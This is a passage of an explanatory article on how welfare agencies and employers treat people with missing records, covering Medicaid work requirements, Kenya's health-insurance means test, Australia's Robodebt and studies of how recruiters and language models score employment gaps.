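Nebraska began applying Medicaid's work requirement early, to new applicants on 1 May 2026 and to existing members on 1 July. About 70,000 people there are subject to it. The state can confirm that about three quarters of them comply, according to WNYC's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules*.

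Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) gives the first results. At least 1,090 people had lost cover or been refused it by September. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92 per cent had failed to provide information the state asked for, as had 84 per cent of refused applicants. The state put another 4,434 applicants who did not get cover under "any other reason", a category it had not explained.

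Nebraska's health department called the introduction very successful. It told NPR that 86 per cent of affected applicants met the requirement or were excluded from it, and that 93 per cent of existing members kept their cover. These figures cover everyone who went through the process, while Georgetown's percentages cover only the people who failed it, so the two sets don't contradict each other.

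The data don't establish Georgetown's conclusion that the vast majority lost coverage because of red tape and not because they weren't working. A person without a job has little reason to answer a letter asking for proof of one, and others may have moved away or found different insurance. *A Closer Look at Nebraska*, an analysis by the health-research organisation KFF, estimates that about 65 per cent of the potentially affected adults without dependent children already work 80 hours a month or attend school. But the automatic check clears many of the potentially affected adults, so the share could be much lower among those who receive a letter. To find out why people lost coverage, Nebraska would have to trace a sample of those it dropped and ask them.

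According to Georgetown, 97 per cent of the 2,449 members whom Nebraska renewed because of their activities had met the $580 income threshold. Georgetown can't confirm that the state found all of this income in its own data, but recorded wages are the easiest thing to check automatically. This matters for people like Carol, because a cleaner who earned twice the threshold in cash would not pass such a check. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of HR 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* notes that Nebraska publishes sample forms for self-attestation, meaning a person's own written statement. Some claimants there may therefore succeed without documents.

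People who should be exempt can also fail for lack of a record. NPR interviewed Eli McCreary of Omaha, who had recently been diagnosed with kidney cancer and also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease. He said a hospital told him he was no longer insured, and that a call-centre worker then explained he hadn't fulfilled his work requirement. He cancelled a scan and other tests. The law exempts people who are "medically frail", but the proof of frailty is often in medical claims, which reach state systems slowly. *Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements* (McIntyre, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard review of the evidence, reports that even the shortest delays in claims for doctor's visits were often about three months. A recent diagnosis can therefore be missing when the state checks.

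### Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018, and there is better evidence on who lost cover there. People aged 30 to 49 had to complete 80 hours of work or other activities a month. Those the state could not clear automatically had to report their hours, at first only through a website. Anyone who failed to comply for three months lost cover for the rest of the calendar year. By December, more than 18,000 people had lost cover, about a quarter of those subject to the rule. A federal judge stopped the programme in March 2019.

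Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements: Results from the First Year in Arkansas*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states by telephone. They estimated that more than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted already met the work requirement or should have been exempt. About a third of those subject to the requirement had heard nothing about it. The uninsured share of low-income Arkansans aged 30 to 49 rose from 10.5 per cent in 2016 to 14.5 per cent in 2018, and employment did not rise significantly.

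The 95 per cent refers to everyone targeted, including people who kept their cover. If fewer than 5 per cent of those targeted failed the requirement and about 25 per cent lost cover, then at least four fifths of the losses were exclusion errors. This assumes that the two figures describe the same group and that people told the interviewers the truth about their work and health. Even if 10 per cent had failed the requirement, most of the losses would have been errors.

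Automatic checks prevented a larger loss of cover. McIntyre and colleagues report that Arkansas and New Hampshire automatically cleared between half and two thirds of the people subject to the rule. Most of the others lost cover in Arkansas, and would have in New Hampshire if the state had not suspended its requirement before dropping anyone. Hartly attributes the great majority of Arkansas's losses to administrative problems, such as people being unable to create the online account they needed to report their hours.

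### Indiana's missing papers

In an earlier case, Indiana's welfare agency recorded missing documents as misconduct. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth more than a billion dollars, to automate applications for food aid, Medicaid and cash benefits. Call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers who had each handled particular families, and claimants sent their documents to a central office for scanning.

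*Automating Inequality* (Eubanks 2018) describes how Indiana could then refuse a claim for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility" if a document was missing, late or unsigned. The state gave the same reason whether a claimant refused to send a payslip, misunderstood the request or sent a fax that the scanning office lost. The agency knew only that it didn't have the document, but it recorded that the claimant had failed to cooperate. The notices often didn't identify the missing document, so people could not tell what to send. In 2012 Indiana's Supreme Court ruled that such notices were too vague to satisfy the constitutional right to due process.

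Eubanks reports that Indiana refused about a million applications in three years, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. Some of that increase may reflect the recession, which led more people to apply. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, avoid this problem by comparing counties that the new system reached at different times. A year after automation, they found, enrolment was 15 per cent lower for food aid, 24 per cent lower for cash benefits and 4 per cent lower for Medicaid. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009. It has since planned to check compliance with the new Medicaid work requirement every three months, twice as often as federal law requires, according to NTD's *CMS Releases Medicaid Work Requirement Guidance for States*.

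### The case for strict proof

Supporters of strict proof are right to worry about fraud. Someone who doesn't work at all could write a statement claiming Carol's five households and 95 hours, and no database would show that the claim was false. If states accepted these statements unchecked, the requirement would bind only people honest enough to admit that they don't meet it. Taxpayers may also be more willing to pay for a programme if they believe that everyone in it qualifies. CMS argues that asking for documents should generally be a minimal burden, because it expects most people to have them to hand.

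Supporters also expect the requirement to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, WNYC reports. That is a weak argument for strict proof in particular, because the government saves as much by dropping Carol as by dropping someone who doesn't work. Before the November delay, CMS projected that the rule would reduce Medicaid enrolment by 2.3 million people in the 2027 fiscal year and by over 3 million in later years, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*. Those reductions can include people like Carol as well as people who don't meet the requirement.

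Official error rates are a weaker measure of fraud than they appear. CMS estimated that 5.09 per cent of federal Medicaid payments in 2024, or about $31 billion, were improper. But insufficient documentation accounted for 79 per cent of that sum, and CMS cautions that such cases generally involve a missed administrative step and don't necessarily indicate fraud. CMS applies the strict default by counting a payment without the right paperwork as an error even if the patient was eligible, so the rate doesn't measure how many ineligible people stricter proof would remove.

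The evidence on automatic renewal is better. During the pandemic, states generally could not remove people from Medicaid, and when that protection ended in 2023 they had to recheck everyone's eligibility. McIntyre and colleagues report that 25 million people lost coverage, about seven in ten of them for procedural reasons such as an incomplete form. New applications rose more in states with many procedural terminations, which suggests those states had dropped many people who were still eligible.

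In states that got federal help to use their existing data better, automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and procedural denials fell by 8.3 points compared with other states. Automatic renewal partly addresses the worry about fraud, because the state checks the same wage record that a claimant would otherwise have to send in. CMS (2026) has announced $200 million in grants to help states improve their systems.

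This doesn't help Carol, because no database contains her work. McIntyre and colleagues note that some of the new criteria, such as caring for a disabled relative, were never part of Medicaid decisions before, so states have little data on them either. As matching improves, cash workers and family carers will probably make up a growing share of the people who still get a letter. States must either trust their statements or demand documents that may not exist.

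A state could accept the statements and investigate a random sample of them, for example by phoning Carol's customers. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, has promised consequences for dishonest statements, and such checks would make that threat more credible. They would also let the state estimate p, the share of unmatched people who really qualify, among those who send a statement. The state would have little reason to demand documents from them if p were 0.95, but much more if it were 0.4.

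## Welfare: when the state estimates an income it cannot see

Carol's state has no record of her work, so it asks her for proof. A government can instead estimate a family's unrecorded income from things it can see, such as a roof or a radio. The family then doesn't have to produce payslips it never received. But if the estimate is too high, the family has no records to disprove it.

### From a household survey to a formula

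The usual method is a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, traces it to the mid-1990s, when the World Bank economist Margaret Grosh helped formalise it for countries where few households had reliable income or tax records. Countries including Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda have since used it.

Statisticians begin with a survey of several thousand households. Interviewers record in detail what each household consumes, because people tend to report their spending more accurately than their earnings. They also record traits such as the wall material, the type of toilet and the schooling of the household's head. A linear regression then estimates a weight for each trait:

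ln(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x stands for one trait, for example 1 if a household has a radio and 0 if it does not. The logarithm stops a few very rich households from dominating the result. It also makes each trait multiply the estimate instead of adding a fixed sum. If the weight for a radio were 0.10, owning one would raise any household's estimate by about 10.5 per cent.

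The agency asks everyone else in the country only about the traits. The formula, which is based on a few thousand measured households, then imputes consumption for millions of unmeasured ones.

Most countries use the estimate to decide who is poor enough for cash or food aid. An error then matters only if it moves a household across the cut-off. Kenya uses it to set what a household pays, so almost any error can change the amount.

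### One rate, two kinds of income

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the country's old public health insurer in October 2024. allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026) reports that the High Court had struck down parts of the new law that July because the public had too little say in it, but an appeal court then suspended the ruling.

Every Kenyan has to register with SHA. Employers deduct 2.75 per cent of a salaried worker's gross pay, while households without a salary pay 2.75 per cent of an income that SHA estimates from a questionnaire, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). The minimum in both cases is 300 shillings a month, or about US$2.30. Only 17 per cent of the workforce has payslips, as Africa Uncensored's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) reports, so most workers' contributions depend on the estimate.

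Africa Uncensored illustrates the formula with a hypothetical couple, Kamau and Wanjiku, who grow maize in rural Murang'a County. Their phone adds 2,970 shillings to their estimated monthly income, their electricity 2,139 and their radio 1,234, while their iron roof subtracts 1,710. They live on 11,000 shillings a month, but the formula estimates their income at 18,500. A salaried worker paid 11,000 would owe 303 shillings, but the couple owe 509. The extra 206 shillings is a penalty for missing records, since the income and the rate are the same in both cases.

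### What the reconstruction found

In May 2026 Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published an investigation of the formula. It is an ordinary linear regression, though news coverage calls it AI. SHA didn't respond to the reporters' request for details until Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to. In November 2025 it disclosed the equation's form and its 43 variables, but not the weights.

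The reporters estimated the weights themselves, using the survey SHA had named, which covered 17,000 households in 2021. Like SHA, they built one formula for towns and another for the countryside. They fitted each to 80 per cent of the households and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

The urban formula explained 66 per cent of the variation in consumption (an R-squared of 0.66), and the rural one explained 46 per cent. Lighthouse Reports says these values are similar to those in other countries. The formulas overestimated consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest households and got it right for 16 per cent. They underestimated it for more than 60 per cent of the richest.

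Of the poorest 40 per cent of households, the formulas wrongly placed 39 per cent above that group (the exclusion error). Of the poorest quarter, they placed more than half too high.

Poor households were more likely to be misclassified if they had something that usually goes with a higher income, such as electricity, a secondary education or a home in a richer county. One woman in the survey worked as a farmhand in Meru County, usually walked four kilometres to her job and ate less than she would have liked. The formula estimated her income at nearly twice its actual level, partly because she had finished high school and had electricity.

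People also keep their possessions and schooling after they lose an income. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes Peris Nduta, who washed other people's clothes until she broke her leg and could no longer work. Friends helped with her first payment, but she couldn't keep up with the rest. The form would show the same walls and roof before and after her injury.

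The 80 per cent figure covers only the poorest households, but People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) took the investigation to mean that 80 to 90 per cent of people would pay too much. An overestimate doesn't always raise the bill, because the 300-shilling minimum applies to every income up to about 10,900 shillings. A household with an income of 5,000 shillings that is estimated at 8,500 pays the same 300 shillings it would pay if the estimate were correct, though that is already 6 per cent of its income.

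Lighthouse Reports acknowledges most of the audit's other limits. The reporters tested a reconstruction, and SHA may have cleaned the data, filled in missing values or adjusted the results in ways it didn't disclose. They also used answers collected by trained interviewers, while real applicants fill in an online form and may make mistakes or not be fully truthful. SHA says it tries to take some answers from government databases instead.

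The survey's own consumption figures also contain some error. A family that forgot to mention some purchases, or had an unusually bad month, would look poorer in the survey than it normally is. The formula's higher estimate might then be closer to the family's usual standard of living, so the audit probably overstates the formula's error somewhat.

### Why the error is built in

A better list of traits would reduce the overestimates but not remove them, because regression pulls estimates towards the average when the evidence is weak, as it does with thin credit files. If the logarithms of consumption and of its estimates roughly follow a bell curve, R-squared is the share of a household's distance from the mean that its estimate keeps on average. A rural household one log unit below the mean consumes 37 per cent of the typical amount. With an R-squared of 0.46, its estimate is on average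 only 0.46 log units below the mean. The formula therefore puts the household's consumption at about 1.7 times its true level (e^0.54 ≈ 1.72). With the urban R-squared of 0.66, the figure would be 1.4 times. Keeping the overstatement to 10 per cent would require an R-squared above 0.90.

The next table applies the rural figure to three households, assuming a typical income of 20,000 shillings a month and treating income and consumption as equal.

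| True income | Average estimate | Premium on true income | Premium on estimate | Share of true income paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,360 | 12,630 | 300 (minimum) | 347 | 4.7% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 550 | 550 | 2.8% |
| 54,370 | 31,680 | 1,495 | 871 | 1.6% |

A flat 2.75 per cent rate has become one that falls as income rises. The minimum premium accounts for part of this at the lowest incomes, and the rest comes from income estimates being pulled towards the average.

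The same assumptions roughly reproduce the audit's exclusion error. A formula with an R-squared of 0.46 would place about 37 per cent of the poorest 40 per cent of households above the line, and one with an R-squared of 0.66 would place about 27 per cent there. Most of the 39 per cent the reporters found could therefore have arisen even if SHA's staff had made no mistakes.

SHA could truthfully say that its estimates are right on average for households that give the same answers, and the reporters could truthfully say that they are too high for most poor households. SHA would be grouping households by their answers, and the reporters by how much they actually consume.

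The designers could have undone the pull toward the mean by dividing each estimate's distance from the mean by R-squared. Poor households would then get the right estimate on average, but this would also magnify the random errors. With an R-squared of 0.46, the average squared error would slightly more than double, and some comfortable families would appear destitute.

Another option was to lower every estimate by 0.54 log units. This would correct the bill for the household one unit below the mean, but it would reduce the total income on which SHA charges premiums by 42 per cent. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a consultancy advising the health ministry, told Africa Uncensored that the government had to choose between the two kinds of error, and that it gave priority to assessing richer households correctly, even if poor ones paid too much. He reasoned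 that a rich person who gets a low bill "will never own up", while a poor person with a high bill can appeal.

That argument depends on appeals working for people who have no records. According to Lighthouse Reports, Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, used the automated appeal line, and SHA refused her without giving a reason. Hers is one case, and the success rate of appeals would be much better evidence. But the household has to prove its case, so appeals are likely to fail most often for the people whose missing records made the estimate necessary.

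### The consultants' warning

SHA had hired IDinsight, a data consultancy, to evaluate the model before the launch. IDinsight's report, which the reporters obtained, called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The consultants found that the survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and that it predated several economic shocks. They considered the model "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay unless it got new training data. These faults add to the error caused by the pull towards the average, which would remain even with a perfect, up-to-date survey.

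No new national data existed, so IDinsight proposed a repair and delivered it days before the launch. A first model would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and further models would place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would then override some results. For example, households headed by someone who was retired, a housewife or out of work would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings, where everyone pays the minimum premium. That would protect many people with no earnings, but it would also give a retired landlord the lowest premium.

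IDinsight estimated that its changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7 per cent, but did not guarantee this. When the reporters rebuilt the revised version, it placed 47 per cent of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54 per cent for the original. Both versions put nearly half of these households in too high a band.

The reporters tested both versions on the 2021 survey, which probably favours the original, because IDinsight had collected newer data partly to correct for changes since 2021. The test shows that the repair didn't fix the basic problem, but not which version would have done better with the people who registered in 2024. It isn't clear whether SHA ever used the repair. The agency told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original.

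### The case for estimating

SHA replied two days after the investigation appeared, and Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* gives the fullest account. The agency argued that proxy means tests are recognised worldwide as good practice, that no data model is flawless and that anyone with a wrong assessment can ask for a review. It also said that 92 per cent of informal households are assessed at 850 shillings a month or less, with 45 per cent at 300 to 500 shillings and 47 per cent at 501 to 850.

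Most bills are small by these figures, but they may still be wrong. A bill of 850 shillings implies a household income of about 30,900, which would be far too high for a couple living on 11,000. By its own figures, SHA now assesses more than half of informal households at more than the flat 500 shillings the old insurer charged informal workers. But the old scheme was voluntary for them, and many had never joined.

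SHA's comparison with the old system is stronger. The agency said in a public statement, reported by People Daily, that the old insurer took 500 shillings from someone earning 10,000, or 5 per cent, and 1,700 from someone earning a million, or 0.17 per cent. Even a poor estimate of income can improve on that. In the table, the household on 7,360 shillings pays 4.7 per cent of its income, compared with 6.8 per cent under the flat fee. The household on 54,370 pays 1.6 per cent instead of 0.9. The formula still takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, but the gap was wider under the flat fee.

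Some of the evidence against the premiums is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't account for household size. Grace, a volunteer who registers people in Nairobi, told Africa Uncensored that most of them get a bill of 650 shillings. The article says this can be 10 per cent or more of income for someone below the poverty line. That is plausible for a person living alone, since the urban line is 7,193 shillings a month. But the audit compares that line with consumption per person, so a family of four at the line would have 28,772 shillings, and the bill would be 2.3 per cent of that. The burden is heaviest for small households and for families far below the line.

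The broader defence is that Kenya has no income records for most workers and that other ways of finding the poor also go wrong. Under a subsidised insurance programme that began in 2020, many counties relied on village elders and health volunteers to choose poor households. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, a policy brief from August 2025, reports that local politicians influenced the lists to reward supporters, and that some eligible families were left out while some ineligible ones were included. Only 48 per cent of the 882,291 enrolled households completed biometric registration, though this reflects poor administration more than poor selection.

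Neither the brief nor the study behind it measured how often the elders chose wrongly. For *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and colleagues interviewed 23 officials and other people involved, and held a workshop with 57 people. Participants also worried that SHA's formula would exclude poor people, invite manipulation and miss what communities mean by poverty.

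Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. Lighthouse Reports notes that some have found proxy tests better than community selection at identifying the poor. It also cites a report for the Australian aid agency in which proxy tests in four countries classified between 44 and 71 per cent of poor households as not poor. The audit didn't compare the Kenyan formula with any alternative, so it can't show that another method would do better.

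A government could also avoid estimating incomes by covering a whole group, such as all young children or everyone in a drought-prone district. KEMRI-Wellcome lists simplicity and the absence of exclusion errors as the strengths of universal schemes, and the cost of including people who aren't poor as their weakness. A government that wants income-based premiums must estimate incomes when records are missing, but it doesn't have to charge the poorest informal households. SHA already exempts some of them by using social protection data to find the neediest, whose premiums the government pays in full, but it has to identify those people correctly too.

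### Kenya since May

Nyambura (2026) reports in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* that SHA promised to refine the tool as it gathers more data from registrations. The means test was still in use in late November 2026.

President William Ruto told parliament on 18 November that 33.7 million people had registered. But not everyone who registers keeps up their contributions, and allAfrica found only 4.78 million active contributors in SHA's report to the end of March. The report lists 4.2 million main members from the formal sector and 12.6 million from the informal sector. If all the formal members were active, as payroll deductions would suggest, fewer than 600,000 of the informal ones were paying, or less than 5 per cent. Possible reasons include wrong income estimates, irregular incomes, doubts about the service and a preference for paying only when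 someone falls ill.

In July Ruto abandoned means-tested funding for university students, and a senator, Boni Khalwale, urged him to scrap SHA as well. Ruto said he dropped the university funding model because it had brought most universities close to closing, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). That reason concerns university finances and is little evidence of whether the means test classified students correctly.

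### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

SHA fills in a missing income using what similar households consume. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, instead used each person's own income. Its calculation required only division, with no survey or regression, but still produced false results.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over a longer period, often a whole year. When the welfare agency had no payslips showing when someone had earned the money, it spread the total evenly over the fortnights. It then compared these averages with the earnings the person had reported while claiming benefits, and treated the difference as undeclared income.

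Leah, a hypothetical fruit packer, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She has no work for the other 13, correctly reports earnings of zero and claims benefits. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she appears to have underreported her earnings by A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

Suppose her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. If she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been due only A$200, so the agency concludes that it overpaid her by A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her pay in the fortnights when she worked, but that doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed no benefits then.

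The A$26,000 is accurate, so more precise tax data would not have helped. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year, but people who move on and off benefits often have uneven incomes. Leah had told the agency what she earned in each fortnight, so the information was not really missing. The agency gave an estimate more weight than her statement and left her to disprove it with payslips she might no longer have. It could reasonably have asked her or her employer about a mismatch between the two figures, but the mismatch alone wasn't evidence of a debt.

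In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish that a person owed money. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some of them fell deep into debt or went without food, and some died by suicide.

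On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, the largest for a class action in Australian history. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. An earlier settlement, reached before the Royal Commission's findings, was worth A$112 million. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

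The case is not quite over. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that funded the class action went to an appeals court over the payout in August. In September, Parliament passed a law to exempt the compensation from certain rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* explains that recipients will pay no tax on the money and that the welfare agency won't count it as income. Without that exemption, a lump sum could have reduced the benefits of people who still claim them. The government expects to make the payments before the end of 2026.

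## Hiring: employment gaps, informal jobs and first-time workers

Marta has worked for six years, but unlike Robodebt's victims, she has no tax office record of her earnings. On her CV, those years look the same as years without a job. An employer who relies on the CV, or on software that scores it, has to guess whether she was working.

### Three blanks on a CV

A blank in a work history can mean that a person had no job, had a job that left no paperwork, or hasn't started work yet. Daniel, a hypothetical warehouse worker, gave up his job two years ago to look after his father. He has done no paid work since, so the blank on his CV is accurate. It could be a sign to an employer that his skills have faded or that he still has duties at home. If he had spent the two years applying for jobs, the blank could also mean that other employers had met him and turned him down.

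The blank in Marta's work record reflects how her customers paid her more than what she can do. She has bought stock, handled cash and dealt with customers for six years, which is much of what a shop supervisor does. But an employer can't easily check her story, and someone who had never worked could also claim to have run a stall.

Zoe, also an invented example, is 18, has just left school and has never had a job. An employer can learn little from her blank work history except that she is young. Like a lender with an empty credit file, the employer can judge her only by an average, in this case the average for first-time workers.

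The employer could ask Daniel whether he is still caring for his father and give him a short skills test. It could phone the wholesaler who supplies Marta. Zoe has no past work to ask about, so the employer would have to test her or try her out.

### Filters on dates

Many employers manage job applications with software that can reject some of them by a fixed rule. A gap filter, for example, rejects an applicant if more than six months passed between the end of one job and the start of the next. It uses no training data and does not estimate how well the person would do the job.

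The best-known figure on hiring filters for employment gaps is now five years old. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *new study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School said that half of US companies had a filter that excluded anyone who had a gap of more than six months or had not been employed in the past six months. Fuller was the lead author of *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a survey-based report from the school and the consultancy Accenture.

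That rule would reject all three applicants. Daniel has been away for two years, Marta has no dated job for the software to find, and Zoe has never been employed. Fuller also described filters that search for particular words. An employer looking for a salesperson may search for "sales experience", a phrase veterans often don't use because they describe their skills in other terms. Marta could fail the same search if she wrote that she "ran a vegetable stall".

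There seems to be no later survey of employers on the same question, so the current share could be higher or lower. The 2021 figure is also a share of companies rather than of vacancies or applicants, and a company with a filter may not use it for every job.

An employer can gain a little by filtering out applicants with employment gaps, even when the filter excludes many suitable people. Suppose 200 people apply for a job. Of the 140 without a gap, 70 are suitable, and of the 60 with a gap, 20 are. If the employer interviews ten people at random, an average of 4.5 will be suitable without the filter and 5 with it. The filter costs almost nothing to run, and the 20 suitable people it rejects bear most of the harm. Nobody learns how well they would have done the job, as with borrowers who are refused loans.

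Some newer software ignores dates. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines a recruitment system whose matching stage doesn't consider how long people held their jobs or whether they took breaks. It compares the vacancy with a person's skills and experience, so a gap can't remove matches, though an unusual career can add them. It uses job titles but not employers' names.

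Daniel's two years away would not count against him at that stage. Marta would get no credit for her six years if she left them out, but listing "market trader" might produce a match even without an employer's name. According to the analysis, the recruiter who reads the CV afterwards, or the client who makes the final choice, could still hold a gap against someone.

### How recruiters rate a career break

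D'hert, El Haj and Baert of Ghent University measured how much recruiters mark people down for a career break (*Couldn't Care Less?*, 2025). They asked 260 professional recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to rate five invented applicants each. The recruiters saw short notes, written as if by a colleague who had already screened the applications. The researchers randomly varied each applicant's age, sex, hobbies and career break, and whether the notes included a remark about availability. They told the recruiters that every applicant met the education and experience requirements. The nine jobs included kitchen worker, nurse and software developer.

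Recruiters rated how strongly they would recommend an interview and a job offer, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The effects in the table are percentages of that scale, so 10 percentage points equal one rating point.

| | Interview rating | Hiring rating |
|---|---|---|
| Break of under a year to give care, compared with no break | −7.9 | −6.9 |
| Break of under a year through unemployment, compared with no break | −17.5 | −16.7 |
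| Further loss if the break lasted one to three years | −5.2 | −3.4 |
| Further loss if it lasted more than three years | −9.0 | −7.5 |

An applicant who had been unemployed for more than three years would lose about 26 points on the interview rating. A carer away for as long would lose about 17, or slightly less, because very long breaks hurt carers somewhat less than unemployed people. Ratings did not clearly depend on whether the carer had looked after a child, a parent or a partner, and they were similar for men and women.

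The recruiters also gave their impressions of each applicant. They rated carers and unemployed people about equally on availability, at 1.1 points below applicants without a break. But they marked unemployed people down twice as much as carers for commitment and almost three times as much for lost skills. They also thought unemployed people, but not carers, were less competent, and they rated carers as warmer than applicants who had worked continuously.

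D'hert's team tested whether a short remark could help. Describing a carer as flexible, or as able to adapt to changing situations, raised the carer's ratings. The same remarks raised the ratings of applicants without a break by about as much, so the difference remained. Saying that a carer had few responsibilities outside work had no clear effect. None of the three remarks helped unemployed applicants.

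These ratings are of imaginary people, none of whom was actually interviewed or hired. D'hert and colleagues describe carers as 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to be interviewed or hired, but a slightly weaker recommendation might change no real decisions or many, depending on how close the candidates are. They also cite earlier experiments with differing results. Carers received lower ratings than unemployed people in one from 2018, while the two groups fared about the same in one from 2023.

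Every applicant with a break in the experiment had a stated reason for it, even if the reason was unemployment, so the experiment doesn't cover Marta's problem. A recruiter who sees six unexplained years might assume that Marta was unemployed and mark her down more than a carer, although she worked the whole time. She would probably do better to describe the stall, but the Ghent team didn't test how recruiters rate work that nobody can confirm.

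It is also unclear how much of the lower rating is a penalty for missing records and how much reflects a real difference in ability. That depends on how people with gaps perform once hired, and Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, say they know of no published study that directly establishes whether such people perform as well as others. Without one, it isn't possible to tell whether 8 points is too much, too little or about right.

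### What language models answer when asked about gaps

Guey's team tested what position large language models take on this unsettled question. They gave ten models two opposite statements, one saying that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and the other saying that such a candidate does not. The models had to choose an answer from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2). The researchers reversed the sign for the second statement, so a model that agreed equally with both would score zero.

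Each model answered 720 times, in 12 languages and with varied instructions. All ten leaned towards equal performance, with averages from +0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to +1.78 for GPT-5.2. Some rejected the negative statement more readily than they accepted the positive one. Qwen3-235B, for instance, tended to disagree with both, scoring +1.27 on the negative statement and −0.21 on the positive one.

A model's answers about employment gaps are a poor guide to how it scores a CV. It might answer that people with gaps work just as well as others and still predict that recruiters will reject them, since both could be true. Many hiring prompts have the model predict something similar, such as the probability that a client will hire the candidate.

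Research on gender gives another reason for caution. The same ten models all leaned towards saying that female managers are more effective than male ones. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent.

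The two studies mostly tested different models. The male and female CVs also differed in some descriptive words, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which accounted for part of the salary gap. These differences mean the results aren't evidence of one model contradicting itself, but they still show that an employer can't rely on a model's answers to opinion questions instead of testing its scores.

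### How language models score gaps and short histories

The most direct test of employment gaps is now dated. In 2023, a team at New York University added statements about parental leave to realistic CVs and asked three models whether each CV belonged in a given job category, such as teaching or construction. According to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), mentioning leave caused Claude to misclassify CVs most often, followed by GPT-3.5, while Google's Bard showed no consistent bias. The models did better when judging summaries instead of full CVs.

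Developers have since replaced all three models several times, so the ranking can't be used to compare current ones. The task was easier than choosing between candidates, because parental leave doesn't change a teacher's occupation. The CVs also gave the reason for each gap, so the test, like the one in Ghent, covered only explained gaps.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that comes closer to Zoe's position. The researchers work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining every value of several traits, including skills, years of experience, daily rate and record on the platform. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model in use on the platform, to rate how likely the client was to hire that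 person on a ten-point scale.

Every combination of traits appeared equally often, so the effect of one trait could not come from another. The largest deductions were for too little experience and for having no previous activity on Malt. The deduction for experience is easy to justify, since the projects asked for at least five years and some profiles had only one. But the projects didn't ask for previous activity on Malt, and a developer with nine years of experience elsewhere would still have lost points for being new to the site.

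Past projects and client ratings can be evidence about a worker's reliability. A newcomer's lack of them is much weaker evidence, because nobody can have a rating before completing a first project. If the platform ranks people by such scores, newcomers will appear lower in the list and find it harder to get a first project. The effect could also depend on how the profile displays a missing rating. The ratings in the experiment were either 0 or 5 stars, and a newcomer shown with 0 stars would look like someone clients disliked.

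Hoffmann and colleagues tested one model, mainly on one occupation and only in French. They also found that a simple weighted sum of the traits explained 90 per cent of the variation in the model's scores. In this case, a large language model behaved much like a scorecard with points for each trait, and an auditor could estimate how much it deducts for a missing platform history in the same way.

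### Missing extras on a CV

Job advertisements often list some qualifications as required and others as preferred. People who learned their work informally, or have only just finished training, may have all the required qualifications but none of the preferred ones. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how four open-weight models, which anyone can download, treat such applicants.

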